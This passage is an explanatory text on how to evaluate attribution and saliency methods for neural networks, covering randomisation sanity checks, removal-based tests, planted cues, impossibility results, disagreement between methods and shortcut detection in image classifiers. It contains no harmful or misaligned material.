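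An image of eight pixels, four black and four white, shows how both can be true. With a black baseline, the black pixels get an attribution of 0 from any network. Suppose the white pixels get 2, 2, −2 and −2 from the trained network, and 2, −2, 2 and −2 from the scrambled one. The rank correlation of these attributions over all eight pixels is 0. Without the signs, both maps have a 0 at every black pixel and a 2 at every white pixel, so the correlation is 1, and heat maps that show only the size of the attributions would look identical.

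The scrambled network's map is not wrong in this example. Only the white pixels differ from the baseline, so only they can account for a difference in the score, whatever the weights are. But the outline of the white area comes from the image, so it is not evidence of what the network has learned.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues tested this in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (2021) by leaving out the factor xi − x′i, the difference between each pixel and the baseline. Without the factor, the maps for Inception looked random after three layers had been scrambled, and they scored about half as high on a standard measure of visual similarity as maps made with it. For a language model that classified film reviews as positive or negative, the explanations changed as soon as scrambling began, with or without the factor. The software represents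 each word by many numbers and adds up their attributions, so positive and negative attributions largely cancel. Kokhlikyan and colleagues advise users to compare their maps with and without the factor. Attributions calculated without it no longer satisfy completeness, so the second map can serve as a check on the first but not replace it.

They also found that scrambling the weights of an image network makes its gradients fluctuate sharply, so the usual number of steps no longer approximates the integral well. Part of the change in a map may therefore be numerical error. A user who runs the weight test on integrated gradients should repeat the completeness check on the scrambled network.

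*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) repeated the weight test on 565 photographs with newer methods and networks. The table gives two measures of similarity between the trained network's map and the scrambled network's map. Rank correlation compares the order of the pixels, ignoring signs, and edge similarity compares the outlines in the two maps. Values near 0 mean the map changed.

| Method | VGG-16, rank correlation | VGG-16, edge similarity | Vision transformer, rank correlation | Vision transformer, edge similarity |
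|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.013 | 0.009 | −0.003 | 0.041 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.084 | 0.101 | 0.010 | 0.038 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.207 | 0.348 | 0.272 | 0.362 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.216 | 0.340 | not tested | not tested |
| Grad-CAM | −0.007 | 0.069 | not tested | not tested |
| LIME | 0.257 | 0.864 | 0.248 | 0.861 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.075 | 0.868 | 0.131 | 0.867 |

Kernel SHAP comes close to passing by rank correlation but fails badly by edge similarity. The software computes the superpixels from the image before it runs the network, so no amount of scrambling changes their outlines. Users comparing Kernel SHAP maps should therefore look at the superpixels' coefficients and ignore their shapes.

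The 2018 findings on gradients and integrated gradients therefore hold up on a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, though that model dates from 2020. The repeat did not include guided backpropagation or the label test, and it left the transformer's normalisation layers and some of its attention weights at their trained values.

### Does the result depend on the task?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the images in the original tests were too simple. An image of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so the trained network and a random network both respond to its strokes. The maps for the two networks can then look alike even if the method is sound.

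To separate the two, they changed the task. They deleted the bottom half of the digit in half of the images and trained a network to tell cut digits from whole ones. The guided backpropagation map for this network differed clearly from the map for a random network, so guided backpropagation passes this version of the test, just as plain gradients do. Yona and Greenfeld accept that an explanation must depend on the model, but conclude that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

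Their experiments show that guided backpropagation can respond to training, but not that it usually does. They compared only two methods, mostly using example images. A radiologist needs to know whether the map would differ between a trained and an untrained network on her own films. A chest film shows one patient in a standard position, so it is more like a centred digit than a picture of several objects. If the map did not differ on her films, that would still be a good reason not to use it, even if the same method passed the test on other images.

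The result of the weight test also depends on the network. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, applied the test to three networks that find and label objects in photographs. They judged 15 detections by six visual criteria, such as whether the scrambled network's map looked like an edge drawing, and combined the results into a score of at most 7. EfficientDet-D0 scored 7 and SSD512 scored 5 with every method. Faster R-CNN scored 5 with integrated gradients but only 1 with guided backpropagation.

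EfficientDet-D0 contains no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation has nothing to alter and reduces to the plain gradient. With Faster R-CNN, scrambling produced a checkerboard pattern in the maps, and the measure of visual similarity stayed high because the patterns looked alike, even though they had shifted across the image. The scores are subjective and the sample is small, but these two effects are enough to show that a method that passes a published test on one network will not necessarily pass it on another.

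Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) propose two ways to repair the test in *Sanity Checks Revisited*. The first averages the maps over noisy copies of the image before comparing them. The second needs no similarity measure because it records how much more complex a map becomes after the whole network is scrambled.

*Playing the Network Backward* compares the calculations behind the maps rather than the maps themselves. It describes the backward pass as a distribution of routes from the score to the pixels and measures the distance between two networks' routes on a scale from 0 to 1. For one form of LRP on the vision transformer, the trained and scrambled networks' routes were roughly 0.96 apart, about as far as those of two separately scrambled networks. Yet the trained and scrambled networks' maps kept a rank correlation of 0.454, the highest of any method tested, so the maps obscured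 the change in the calculation. Comparing routes helps to locate the fault, but as the paper says, it does not make such a map adequate for debugging, because the user sees only the map.

### Removing what the map marks

If the features an explanation marks matter to the network, removing them should lower the network's score. In pixel flipping, which Bach and colleagues introduced in their work on LRP, the tester removes pixels in order of attribution, highest first, and records the score after each step. Petsiuk and colleagues call this kind of test deletion and pair it with insertion, which starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first. The area under the score curve summarizes each test, and a good ranking gives a small area for deletion and a large one for insertion.

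The film with two findings shows why one needs both. Either finding alone brings the score to 1, and a third feature, a rib, has no effect. The areas below come from joining the scores with straight lines.

| Ranking from the map | Scores during deletion | Area (lower is better) | Scores during insertion | Area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding, finding, rib | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.83 |
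| Finding, rib, finding | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.83 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.83 |
| Rib, finding, finding | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.83 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.50 |

A map that ranks the rib above the second finding still gets a perfect insertion score. The deletion test penalizes that mistake, but it gives the same score to a map that makes the worse mistake of ranking the rib first. A random ranking would average 0.72 in both tests, and an area of 0.7 can't be interpreted without that comparison. A method that does no better than random has failed for that network and that way of removing features. A method that does better has put some influential features near the top, though the test uses only the order of the attributions, not their size.

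The main objection, which Wang and colleagues raise against removal in general, is that the score may fall only because the altered image is unlike the training data. Some patterns of removed pixels are also less like the training data than others. A map that scatters its highest values produces grey speckle across the image, while a smooth map produces one grey blotch, so the test partly measures how the network reacts to speckle and blotches.

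### Retraining after the removal

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured this effect. When a random 90% of the pixels in photographs were erased, a network trained on intact photographs got almost all of them wrong. A network trained from scratch on the erased photographs got over 60% right, compared with about 77% for intact photographs. Most of the first network's drop in accuracy therefore came from the images being unlike its training data, not from lost information.

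Their remedy is ROAR, short for remove and retrain:

1. Compute a map for every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the highest-ranked share of pixels in each image, say 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, and repeat with other shares of pixels.
5. Do the same with pixels chosen at random.

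If a method finds the informative pixels, removing them should lower accuracy faster than removing random pixels. Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did not pass this test, and averaging over noisy copies of the input, as ordinary SmoothGrad does, did not help. Only two variants of SmoothGrad clearly beat random removal. One squares the gradients before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance over the noisy copies.

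These results do not show that the maps are unfaithful, because the network retrained for ROAR is not the network that the maps explain. ROAR measures whether the marked pixels contain information about the label that the rest of the image lacks. For the pneumonia network that relies only on the hospital's marker, a faithful map leads ROAR to remove the marker from every film. The new network learns to recognise the cloudy patch instead, so its accuracy hardly falls and the faithful map scores poorly. Hooker and colleagues recognise that a small drop can mean the removed pixels were redundant.

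The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class. If a method marks the strokes of a handwritten digit exactly, and the tester paints them grey, the retrained network can still recognise the digit from the grey strokes. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that this leak strongly affects the results. Their alternative, ROAD, replaces each removed pixel with a noisy average of its neighbours, which makes the removed area harder to detect. ROAD needs no retraining, and they report that it cuts computing time by up to 99%. It also tests the network that the user wants explained, though the filled images may still differ from those the network was trained on.

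ROAR's findings predate 2025 and come from ResNet-50, a convolutional network. *Playing the Network Backward* tested ResNet-50 and a vision transformer by pixel flipping without retraining, so its results neither confirm nor contradict ROAR's.

### Planting the answer

Researchers can avoid the argument about removal by arranging the data so that the network has to rely on a particular feature. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) does this by reassigning the labels so that the original content no longer predicts them, then altering each input according to its new label.

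One could label chest films by coin toss and put a small marker in the corner of each positive one. A network that ignores the marker will be right half the time on new films. If the network is right 96% of the time, the marker must decide its answer on at least 92% of the films, because it can do no better than 50% on the rest (0.92 + 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.96). The tester therefore knows where the attributions should fall without relying on any explanation.

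The result needs a comparison with chance. A marker of 20 × 20 pixels covers 0.8% of an image of 224 × 224 pixels. A method that places 8% of its total attribution on the marker puts ten times as much there as an even spread would, but 92% of the attribution shown to the radiologist is still elsewhere.

Zhou and colleagues found deficiencies in common heat maps and in two methods of explaining text classifiers. They recommend that, before anyone uses a new method, developers test it on data altered so that the correct explanation is known. Yona and Greenfeld also used altered tasks with known answers, but their results were more favourable. In one task, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to images of digits. They trained one network to name the digit and another to name the addition, each to 99% accuracy. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both marked the digit for the first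 network and the shape for the second.

A harder version used pairs of photographs placed side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. The label depended only on the photograph that belonged to a fixed group of five classes. The network was about 77% accurate, and both methods marked the relevant photograph in the examples shown. The two papers do not really conflict, because finding which half of a picture matters is much easier than finding a marker that covers less than 1% of it.

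The network classifies films without the planted marker as negative because the corner is empty, so a correct map should mark the empty corner. If the corner is black, integrated gradients with a black baseline gives it an attribution of exactly 0. A test that scores only the positive films would miss this failure.

Failing to find the planted cue is strong evidence against a method, since the cue is the only thing worth learning and the tester knows where it is. Finding it is weaker evidence in the method's favor, because a network trained on real films combines many faint cues, some of them overlapping, and a method that finds one strong cue may still miss those. The test also covers only cues the tester has thought of, whereas users are usually more worried about the ones they haven't.

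### When the tests disagree

*Playing the Network Backward* applied several tests to the same networks and photographs, so we can see whether the tests favour the same methods. The table shows its results for ResNet-50. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest value falls on the object named by the class. Pixel flipping removes about 520 pixels at a time, and its score in the table is roughly the average class score, before conversion to a probability, while the first 5% of the image is removed. Patch removal works the same way with squares 39 pixels wide, but continues until the whole image is gone. The LRP variant gives extra weight to positive contributions.

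| Method | Pointing game (higher is better) | Pixel flipping (lower is better) | Patch removal (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.556 | 6.33 | 5.027 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.789 | 6.05 | 4.429 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.635 | 6.27 | 4.949 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.727 | 5.97 | 4.515 |
| LRP | 0.842 | 5.69 | 3.935 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.873 | 6.42 | 4.344 |
| LIME | 0.926 | 6.37 | 4.759 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.965 | 6.26 | 4.727 |

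LIME beats DeepLIFT in the pointing game, 0.926 to 0.727, but does worse in pixel flipping, 6.37 to 5.97. Both differences are well outside the margins of error. Part of LIME's advantage comes from the scoring. Every pixel in a superpixel has the same value, so LIME's highest value covers hundreds of pixels, and it counts as a hit if any of them touches the object. When the researchers drew a single pixel at random from that area, LIME and Kernel SHAP lost most of their advantage. Like overlap with a lesion's outline, the pointing game measures plausibility more than faithfulness.

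The two removal tests also disagree. Grad-CAM ranks last of the eight methods when single pixels are removed but second when whole patches are, probably because its map for this network has only 7 × 7 cells. Its top 5% of pixels therefore form one or two blotches, and the network can still recognise the object from the rest of the image. Plain gradients scatter the same number of grey pixels across the image and do more damage at first, but they are the worst guide to which patches matter. On VGG-16, DeepLIFT does better than LIME at pixel flipping (13.05 against 16.66) but worse at patch removal (6.049 against 5.785).

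The tests partly agree, since LRP leads in both removal columns and does well in the pointing game. But they disagree on whether Grad-CAM or gradients is better, so a user choosing between those two must decide what size of feature she wants to know about. A radiologist who wants to know which region of the lung the score depends on should give more weight to patch removal than to pixel flipping.

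Many papers also report stability under small changes to the input as a virtue, but it can conflict with the weight test. The LRP map that changed least when the researchers added noise to the image also changed least when they scrambled the vision transformer's weights.

Tuning makes the conflict worse. *Playing the Network Backward* introduces an adjustable version of LRP and chose its settings twice on 50 separate photographs, once for overlap with the object and once for the removal tests. On the vision transformer, the settings chosen for overlap placed 71% of the attribution on the object, and those chosen for the removal tests placed 55%. In pixel flipping over the first 20% of the image, the settings chosen for the removal tests did better, scoring 6.78 against 7.48. The paper reports both versions. A vendor who reports only one test can tune the explanations to it, so an auditor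 should find out which test the vendor used to choose the settings and then run a different one.

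## What can and cannot be inferred from attribution scores

A faithful attribution can still lead a reader to a wrong conclusion. A credit officer cannot infer from a positive attribution for income that more income would raise the applicant's score. Nor can a developer infer from an attribution of 0 for the hospital's marker that the network ignores the marker. A score that depends on a single input is enough to show why.

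### False inferences

Suppose the score is f(x) = x² − x, the baseline is 0 and the input is 1. The score is 0 at both points, so completeness requires an attribution of 0. But the slope at the input is 1, and raising x from 1 to 1.1 raises the score by 0.11. The attribution is 0 because the score falls as x goes from 0 to 0.5 and rises by the same amount from 0.5 to 1.

The sign of an attribution can also differ from the sign of the slope at the input. If f(x) = 0.75x² − x, the score falls from 0 at the baseline x = 0 to −0.25 at the input x = 1, so the attribution is −0.25, although the slope at the input is +0.5. For −f(x), the attribution is +0.25, although increasing x slightly from the input lowers the score.

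| Score | Attribution | Slope at the input | Change in score when x rises to 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² − x | 0 | 1 | +0.11 |
| 0.75x² − x | −0.25 | 0.5 | +0.06 |
| x − 0.75x² | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.06 |

With only one feature, completeness fixes the attribution, so integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and SHAP all give the numbers in the table. These numbers correctly account for the difference from the baseline, but they don't show what happens when the feature changes from its present value, which is what an applicant who wants a better score needs to know. Researchers also confuse the two. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) cite a study of eligibility rules for clinical trials that took near-zero Shapley values to mean that a rule had no effect on the survival result.

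A non-zero attribution also does not show that a feature is connected with the disease. Suppose X-ray films vary in exposure, so that the brightness of the lung is the infection plus the exposure, while the brightness of an empty corner is the exposure alone. A good network would subtract the corner's brightness from the lung's. If the infection is 1 and the exposure is 0.3, the lung's brightness is 1.3 and the corner's is 0.3. With a baseline of 0, the lung's attribution is 1.3 and the corner's is −0.3, even though the corner by itself carries no information about infection.

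Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists gradients, LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation among the methods that give suppressors non-zero attributions, and treats this as a flaw. It doesn't seem to be one when the question is what the network uses, because the network does use the corner. But a radiologist could mistake the corner for a sign of disease, or a developer could mistake it for a spurious cue and remove it, which would make the network worse.

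### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the problem with inferring slopes extends beyond a few odd functions. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is linear if, when the model's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does the usual version of SHAP, which treats the features as independent.

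The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around the input, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes the user is asking about. If the input is 1 and the user asks about changes of up to 0.1, a baseline of 0 qualifies. Second, the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this because they compute piecewise linear functions.

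Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's inference as a hypothesis test. The user must decide between two descriptions of how the score responds to a feature near the input, for instance that it stays flat or that it rises. She sees only the attributions, and she may toss a coin if they leave her unsure. Specificity is her chance of accepting "flat" when the score is flat. Sensitivity (which has nothing to do with the sensitivity axioms) is her chance of rejecting "flat" when the score rises. Both refer to the worst case among all the networks that fit the description. The theorem states that

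specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who ignores the attributions and rejects "flat" with probability p has a specificity of 1 − p and a sensitivity of p, which exactly meets the bound, so reading the attributions is not guaranteed to improve on this.

Two small networks show how the proof works. The input is again 1, the baseline is 0, and the user asks about input changes of up to 0.1. Network A scores 0 everywhere. Network B scores x − 1 between 0.9 and 1.1, and its score runs in a straight line from 0 at the baseline to −0.1 at 0.9. Both networks score 0 at the input and at the baseline, so both get an attribution of 0, although A is flat near the input and B has a slope of 1. A user who sees only the attribution has to treat them alike. If she rejects "flat" with probability p, her specificity is at most 1 − p because of A and her sensitivity is at most p because of B, so the two sum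 to at most 1, which gives the bound.

The same construction can produce any attribution. If a network scores 0 near the input and −5 at the baseline, the feature gets an attribution of 5, although small changes to it near the input don't affect the score. The argument extends to many features if the score is a sum of functions, one per feature. Because attribution is linear, each function can be adjusted separately to give its feature any attribution.

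This worst-case result shows that misleading networks exist, but not that training tends to produce them. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also work out an average case for the functions axⁿ − x, where n is fixed and at least 2, and a comes from a standard normal distribution. With an input of 1 and baselines for which xⁿ averages between 0.5 and 1, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs in more than a quarter of cases. A baseline of 0 is outside that range, but with n = 2 it still gives opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and 1, which happens about 15% of the time.

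### Experiments on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether trained networks cause the same problem, using five tables of data (on wine, credit approval, chess, bacterial proteins and the age of abalone) and three sets of images (handwritten digits, clothing and small colour photographs). They trained ten networks on each dataset from different random starts. For 20 test cases per network, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the scores. This gave them the right answers to two questions.

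The first task was recourse, finding the change that would improve a score. The researchers asked whether raising or lowering the feature gave the higher score on average. The second task was spotting spurious cues. For this, they asked whether the score was unusually responsive to the feature, meaning that it varied more than in 80% of a set of comparison cases. They then tried to answer both questions from the attributions alone, using the signed value for recourse and the size for spurious cues, with 40 cut-offs.

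SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Integrated gradients generally did worse when the baseline set every feature to its average than when it set every feature to its lowest value, though nobody could have known that in advance. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than chance on some of the tabular datasets and no better on others. On images, no method clearly beat chance. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that networks trained on tabular data learn simpler functions, for which a slope is more informative.

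The image results are less informative about how people use heat maps, because the test sampled ten single pixels at a time, whereas a radiologist asks about regions. Most pixels in a picture of a handwritten digit are also black, so integrated gradients with a black baseline always gives them 0. The results on tables are more informative because each feature is something a person might want to change. They suggest that someone refused a loan should not use SHAP values to decide which of their circumstances to change.

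### Inferences that survive

If the score is a weighted sum of the features, a feature's attribution is its weight times its distance from the baseline, so dividing by that distance gives the slope. Some other restricted classes of model are also exempt from the theorem. For example, if a bank knows that its score either always rises or always falls with income, the sign of the attribution shows which, because the score cannot change direction between the baseline and the input. Bilodeau and colleagues note that their proof still works if there is only a limit on how steep the score may be.

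The gradient is well suited to inferring whether a network responds to very small changes in a feature. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a gradient-based test can tell a responsive feature from an unresponsive one with a specificity and sensitivity of 1 if the change is small enough, while complete and linear methods do no better than guessing on the same task. How small the change must be depends on the network.

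Anyone who can run the network can test a change more directly by making it and looking at the new score. A credit officer who wants to know whether $200 more income would alter the result needs one extra run. Checking a whole range of values takes more runs. Suppose the slope never exceeds 1 and the user wants to detect a change of 0.01 in the score somewhere within a range of 0.05. If there is such a change, the score must differ from its starting value over at least a fifth of the range, so 11 randomly chosen values would detect it with a probability of at least 91%.

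The number of model runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a 90% chance of detecting a ten-pixel watermark takes roughly 20,000 runs. Attributions could still help to choose which features to test first, but an attribution of 0 is not a good reason to leave a feature out.

### When methods disagree

For the film with two findings, the methods described so far give each finding a score of 0, 0.5 or 0.2. All three scores are correct, but each measures something different.

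| Attribution of each finding | Method | Question |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gradient | Would the score change if this finding became slightly fainter? |
| 0 | Occlusion | Would the score change if this finding disappeared and the other stayed? |
| 0.5 | Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, SHAP | What is this finding's share of the rise from 0 to 1, compared with a film that shows neither? |
| 0.2 | LIME, with more weight on close copies | What is this finding's coefficient in the weighted sum that best imitates the network near this film? |

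Averaging the three numbers would produce one that answers none of the questions.

People who use these methods at work often run into such conflicts. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. They looked at which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign, and paid little attention to the values themselves, which 24 of them considered impossible to compare between methods.

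Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures. The last two cover only features that the user selects. Suppose one method ranks the top features of a loan application as income (+), debt (−), years in the job (+) and age (+), and another ranks them as income (−), years in the job (+), debt (−) and postcode (+). Here the selected features are the three that both lists share, which are income, debt and years in the job.

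| Measure | What it counts | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top features that both lists contain | 0.75 |
| Rank agreement | Share that both contain in the same position | 0.25 |
| Sign agreement | Share that both contain with the same sign | 0.5 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the order of the selected features | 0.5 |
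| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs of selected features in the same order | 0.67 |

They applied the measures to six methods on data about criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. For a network trained on the defendants' data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations in some cases, meaning the two methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. Feature agreement scores were higher, but the data had only seven features and the measure compared the top five, so two random lists would score 0.71 on average.

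On the two tabular datasets, gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. This is what one would expect if agreement depends mostly on what the methods measure, since gradients and SmoothGrad measure slopes, while the other two measure contributions relative to a baseline. The number of features also mattered. On news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both used whole objects as regions, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 when compared pixel by pixel.

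Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 students, researchers and engineers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it was an option and gradient × input in 7.0%. Hardly any of them seem to have considered what each method measures. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent its paper was, and another third were that the explanation matched their intuition, which is a judgement of plausibility.

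Fourteen of the participants had met such conflicts between explanations in their own work. Seven resolved them with personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and two proposed measuring faithfulness. Krishna and colleagues report the first two groups together as 86%, but that is only 12 people. Even so, a free choice between explanations is worrying when the person choosing has a stake in the answer, as a lender does when defending a refusal.

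*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes adding agreement between explanation methods to the network's training objective, so that a developer can control how much the methods differ. This changes the network and may spare its users some confusion. But two methods can agree and still lead users to the same false inference, as integrated gradients and SHAP do for x² − x.

### Rankings of correlated features

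Even a single method can give conflicting rankings if the developer retrains the network. When two features carry nearly the same information, such as income and tax paid, one network may rely mainly on income and another, equally accurate, mainly on tax. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking can then meet three requirements at once. It cannot be faithful to each network's attributions, stay the same for all retrained networks, and put every pair of features in order. (They call the last requirement completeness, but it has nothing to do with attributions adding up.)

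If income has a higher attribution score than tax in one network and a lower score in another, any fixed ranking that puts one feature above the other must be wrong for one of the networks. This proof nearly restates its premise, so the interesting question is how often retrained models reverse the order.

Caraker and colleagues ranked features by their average absolute SHAP values. In a standard breast cancer dataset, two measurements of cell size with a correlation of 0.98 changed order in 48% of comparisons between retrained models made of decision trees, close to the 50% expected by chance. Between 20 neural networks, they changed order in 40% of comparisons. Of all 435 pairs of features, 87% changed order in more than 10% of comparisons between these networks. Rerunning Kernel SHAP on one fixed network changed the order of only 11% of pairs that often, so most of the instability came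 from retraining rather than sampling.

Correlation alone does not make the ranking of two features unstable. In data on 32,581 loans, the borrower's age and the length of her credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much and the order was stable. In a survey of 77 public datasets, also with tree models, 52 had at least one correlated pair that changed order more than a tenth of the time, though datasets with many features were likely to qualify because one pair was enough. Explanations for individuals also changed in a simulation with five correlated kinds of income, where 43.2% of 6,602 refused applicants got a different top reason depending on which of 25 models the lender used.

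The work is a preprint by independent researchers, with no indication of peer review. They checked their proofs with a computer program, but that check does not cover the experiments. The preprint also misdescribes the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as showing that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, although integrated gradients has both. It recommends averaging the attributions of at least 25 models and reporting ties where the order remains unclear. The average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, but a hospital uses one network and needs to know what that network does.

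*Signal or noise?* reports similar evidence from networks that classify electrocardiograms. It compared networks trained on the same data from different random seeds and found an average correlation of only 0.52 between their attribution maps. The paper appeals to the axiom of implementation invariance, which requires networks that compute the same function to have the same attributions. But networks with similar accuracy can compute different functions, so the maps may differ because the networks do. Either way, a researcher who wants to learn which part of a heartbeat indicates a disease should not rely on the map from one network.

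### Interactions and intermediate steps

Attributions to inputs also do not show how features combine or what the network computes on the way to its score. On the film with two findings, integrated gradients gives each finding 0.5 if either is enough for a score of 1, if the score is the product x1·x2 (which requires both), or if the score is their average. But removing one finding would leave the score at 1 in the first case, cut it to 0 in the second and cut it to 0.5 in the third. Sun and colleagues recover some of this structure by scoring the links in their causal diagram instead of the features, but the diagram does not cover the network's layers. Recent research in mechanistic interpretability looks for patterns of activity in the intermediate layers that correspond to recognisable concepts. Researchers map how these patterns influence one another, then switch some of them off to see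 whether the output changes as expected from the map. Such a map could in principle show whether a network combines two findings into one internal signal for pneumonia or adds them separately. Most of this work concerns language models, and its maps also simplify the network, so they need testing for faithfulness as heat maps do.

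## Looking for the cues a network relies on

Developers and scientists can change an input and run the network again, which a credit officer or radiologist usually cannot do. An attribution too weak to support a conclusion may still give them a good hint about what to test, and attribution methods have their best track record when used this way.

Researchers call reliance on a spurious cue Clever Hans behaviour. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) traces the name to Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading the faces of the people who asked him questions. Someone watching Hans might have guessed this, but it was confirmed only when the faces were hidden and he could not answer.

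### From a map to a test

For a network that scores chest X-rays for pneumonia, the search has five steps.

1. Compute maps for many films with the same method and settings, including films from every hospital and films that the network got wrong.
2. Look for a pattern that recurs, such as a bright spot in the same corner.
3. Form a hypothesis that a test could refute, such as "the marker in the corner raises the pneumonia score".
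4. Alter the marker and leave the rest of the film alone. Remove it from films that have it and add it to films that lack it.
5. Measure the change in the score, and compare it with the change from edits of the same size elsewhere on the film.

The maps only help form the hypothesis. Suppose removing the marker lowers the average score from 0.9 to 0.2, while replacing other patches of the same size lowers it by 0.02. The network then relies on the marker, whatever the maps looked like. If removing the marker changes nothing, the network may still use it, because other evidence may keep the score high, as either finding does on the film with two findings. Adding the marker to a film with no other evidence of pneumonia would reveal this, so step 4 needs both kinds of edit.

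### The tag on the horse photographs

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the local edge patterns in an image and takes a weighted sum. They recognised horses about equally well, with average precision of 81.60% for the deep network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier.

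The deep network's LRP maps marked the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's maps marked the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag from one online picture collection. When the researchers removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, it classified the picture as a horse. Removing the tag hardly affected the deep network. The test scores did not reveal the problem because the test photographs had the same tags as the training photographs.

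This well-known example is therefore not about a deep network, but the deep network also relied on a spurious cue. It accepted only square images, so the software filled out the others by repeating their border pixels. The border of an aeroplane image is mostly blue sky, and the network had learned to recognise aeroplanes partly by this padding. The researchers missed this when they inspected maps for all 20 classes. They found it by clustering the maps, and then confirmed that a different kind of padding strongly changed the output.

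Their clustering method, spectral relevance analysis, shrinks each map to a small grid and measures how similar the maps are to one another. In its simplest form, it then computes

L = D − W

where W is the table of similarities and D has each map's total similarity to the others on its diagonal. The eigenvalues of L show how many groups there are. With four maps in two identical pairs, where the similarity is 1 within each pair and 0 between the pairs, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the two zeros mean two groups. If one map in the first pair also has a similarity of 0.1 to one map in the second, the eigenvalues become about 0, 0.1, 2 and 2.1. The jump after the second value still indicates two groups.

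The method found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps: horse and rider, hurdles, the tag on upright photographs and the tag on wide ones. Clustering the photographs instead of the maps sorted them by scene and colour. A person still has to look at each group and decide whether its pattern is a legitimate reason to label a photograph "horse".

Lapuschkin and colleagues also give an example of why one should edit a photograph and not just compare different photographs. A hurdle in the photograph seemed to affect how well the deep network recognised horses, but its maps marked the jumping horse and its rider, not the hurdle. Horses hold a different pose when they jump, so comparing photographs with and without a hurdle mixed the effect of the pose with that of the hurdle. Editing the hurdle out of the photographs would separate the two.

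### Markers and shoulders on COVID-19 films

Early in the pandemic, many researchers trained networks to detect COVID-19 on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another. Any consistent difference between the sources then predicts the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks this way on 408 positive X-rays from publications and websites and 112,120 negative X-rays from one American hospital. On X-rays from other hospitals, the networks lost half their predictive performance.

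The loss showed that something was wrong, and DeGrave and colleagues looked for the cause with expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines, here the negative training films. The maps sometimes marked the lungs, but they also marked the image edges, the diaphragm and the letters that technicians place on a film to show the patient's left or right side. The style of these letters differed between the sources.

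The researchers then swapped the letters between a positive and a negative film. The table gives the change in the log odds of COVID-19. In a second test, shown in the last row, they moved the shoulders of a negative film to the top corners, where shoulders tend to appear in positive films.

| Edit | Change in log odds | Effect on the odds | Random edits with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters from the negative film onto the positive one | −5.63 | Divided by about 280 | 0 of 1,000 |
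| Letters from the positive film onto the negative one | +13.85 | Multiplied by about 1 million | 4 of 1,000 |
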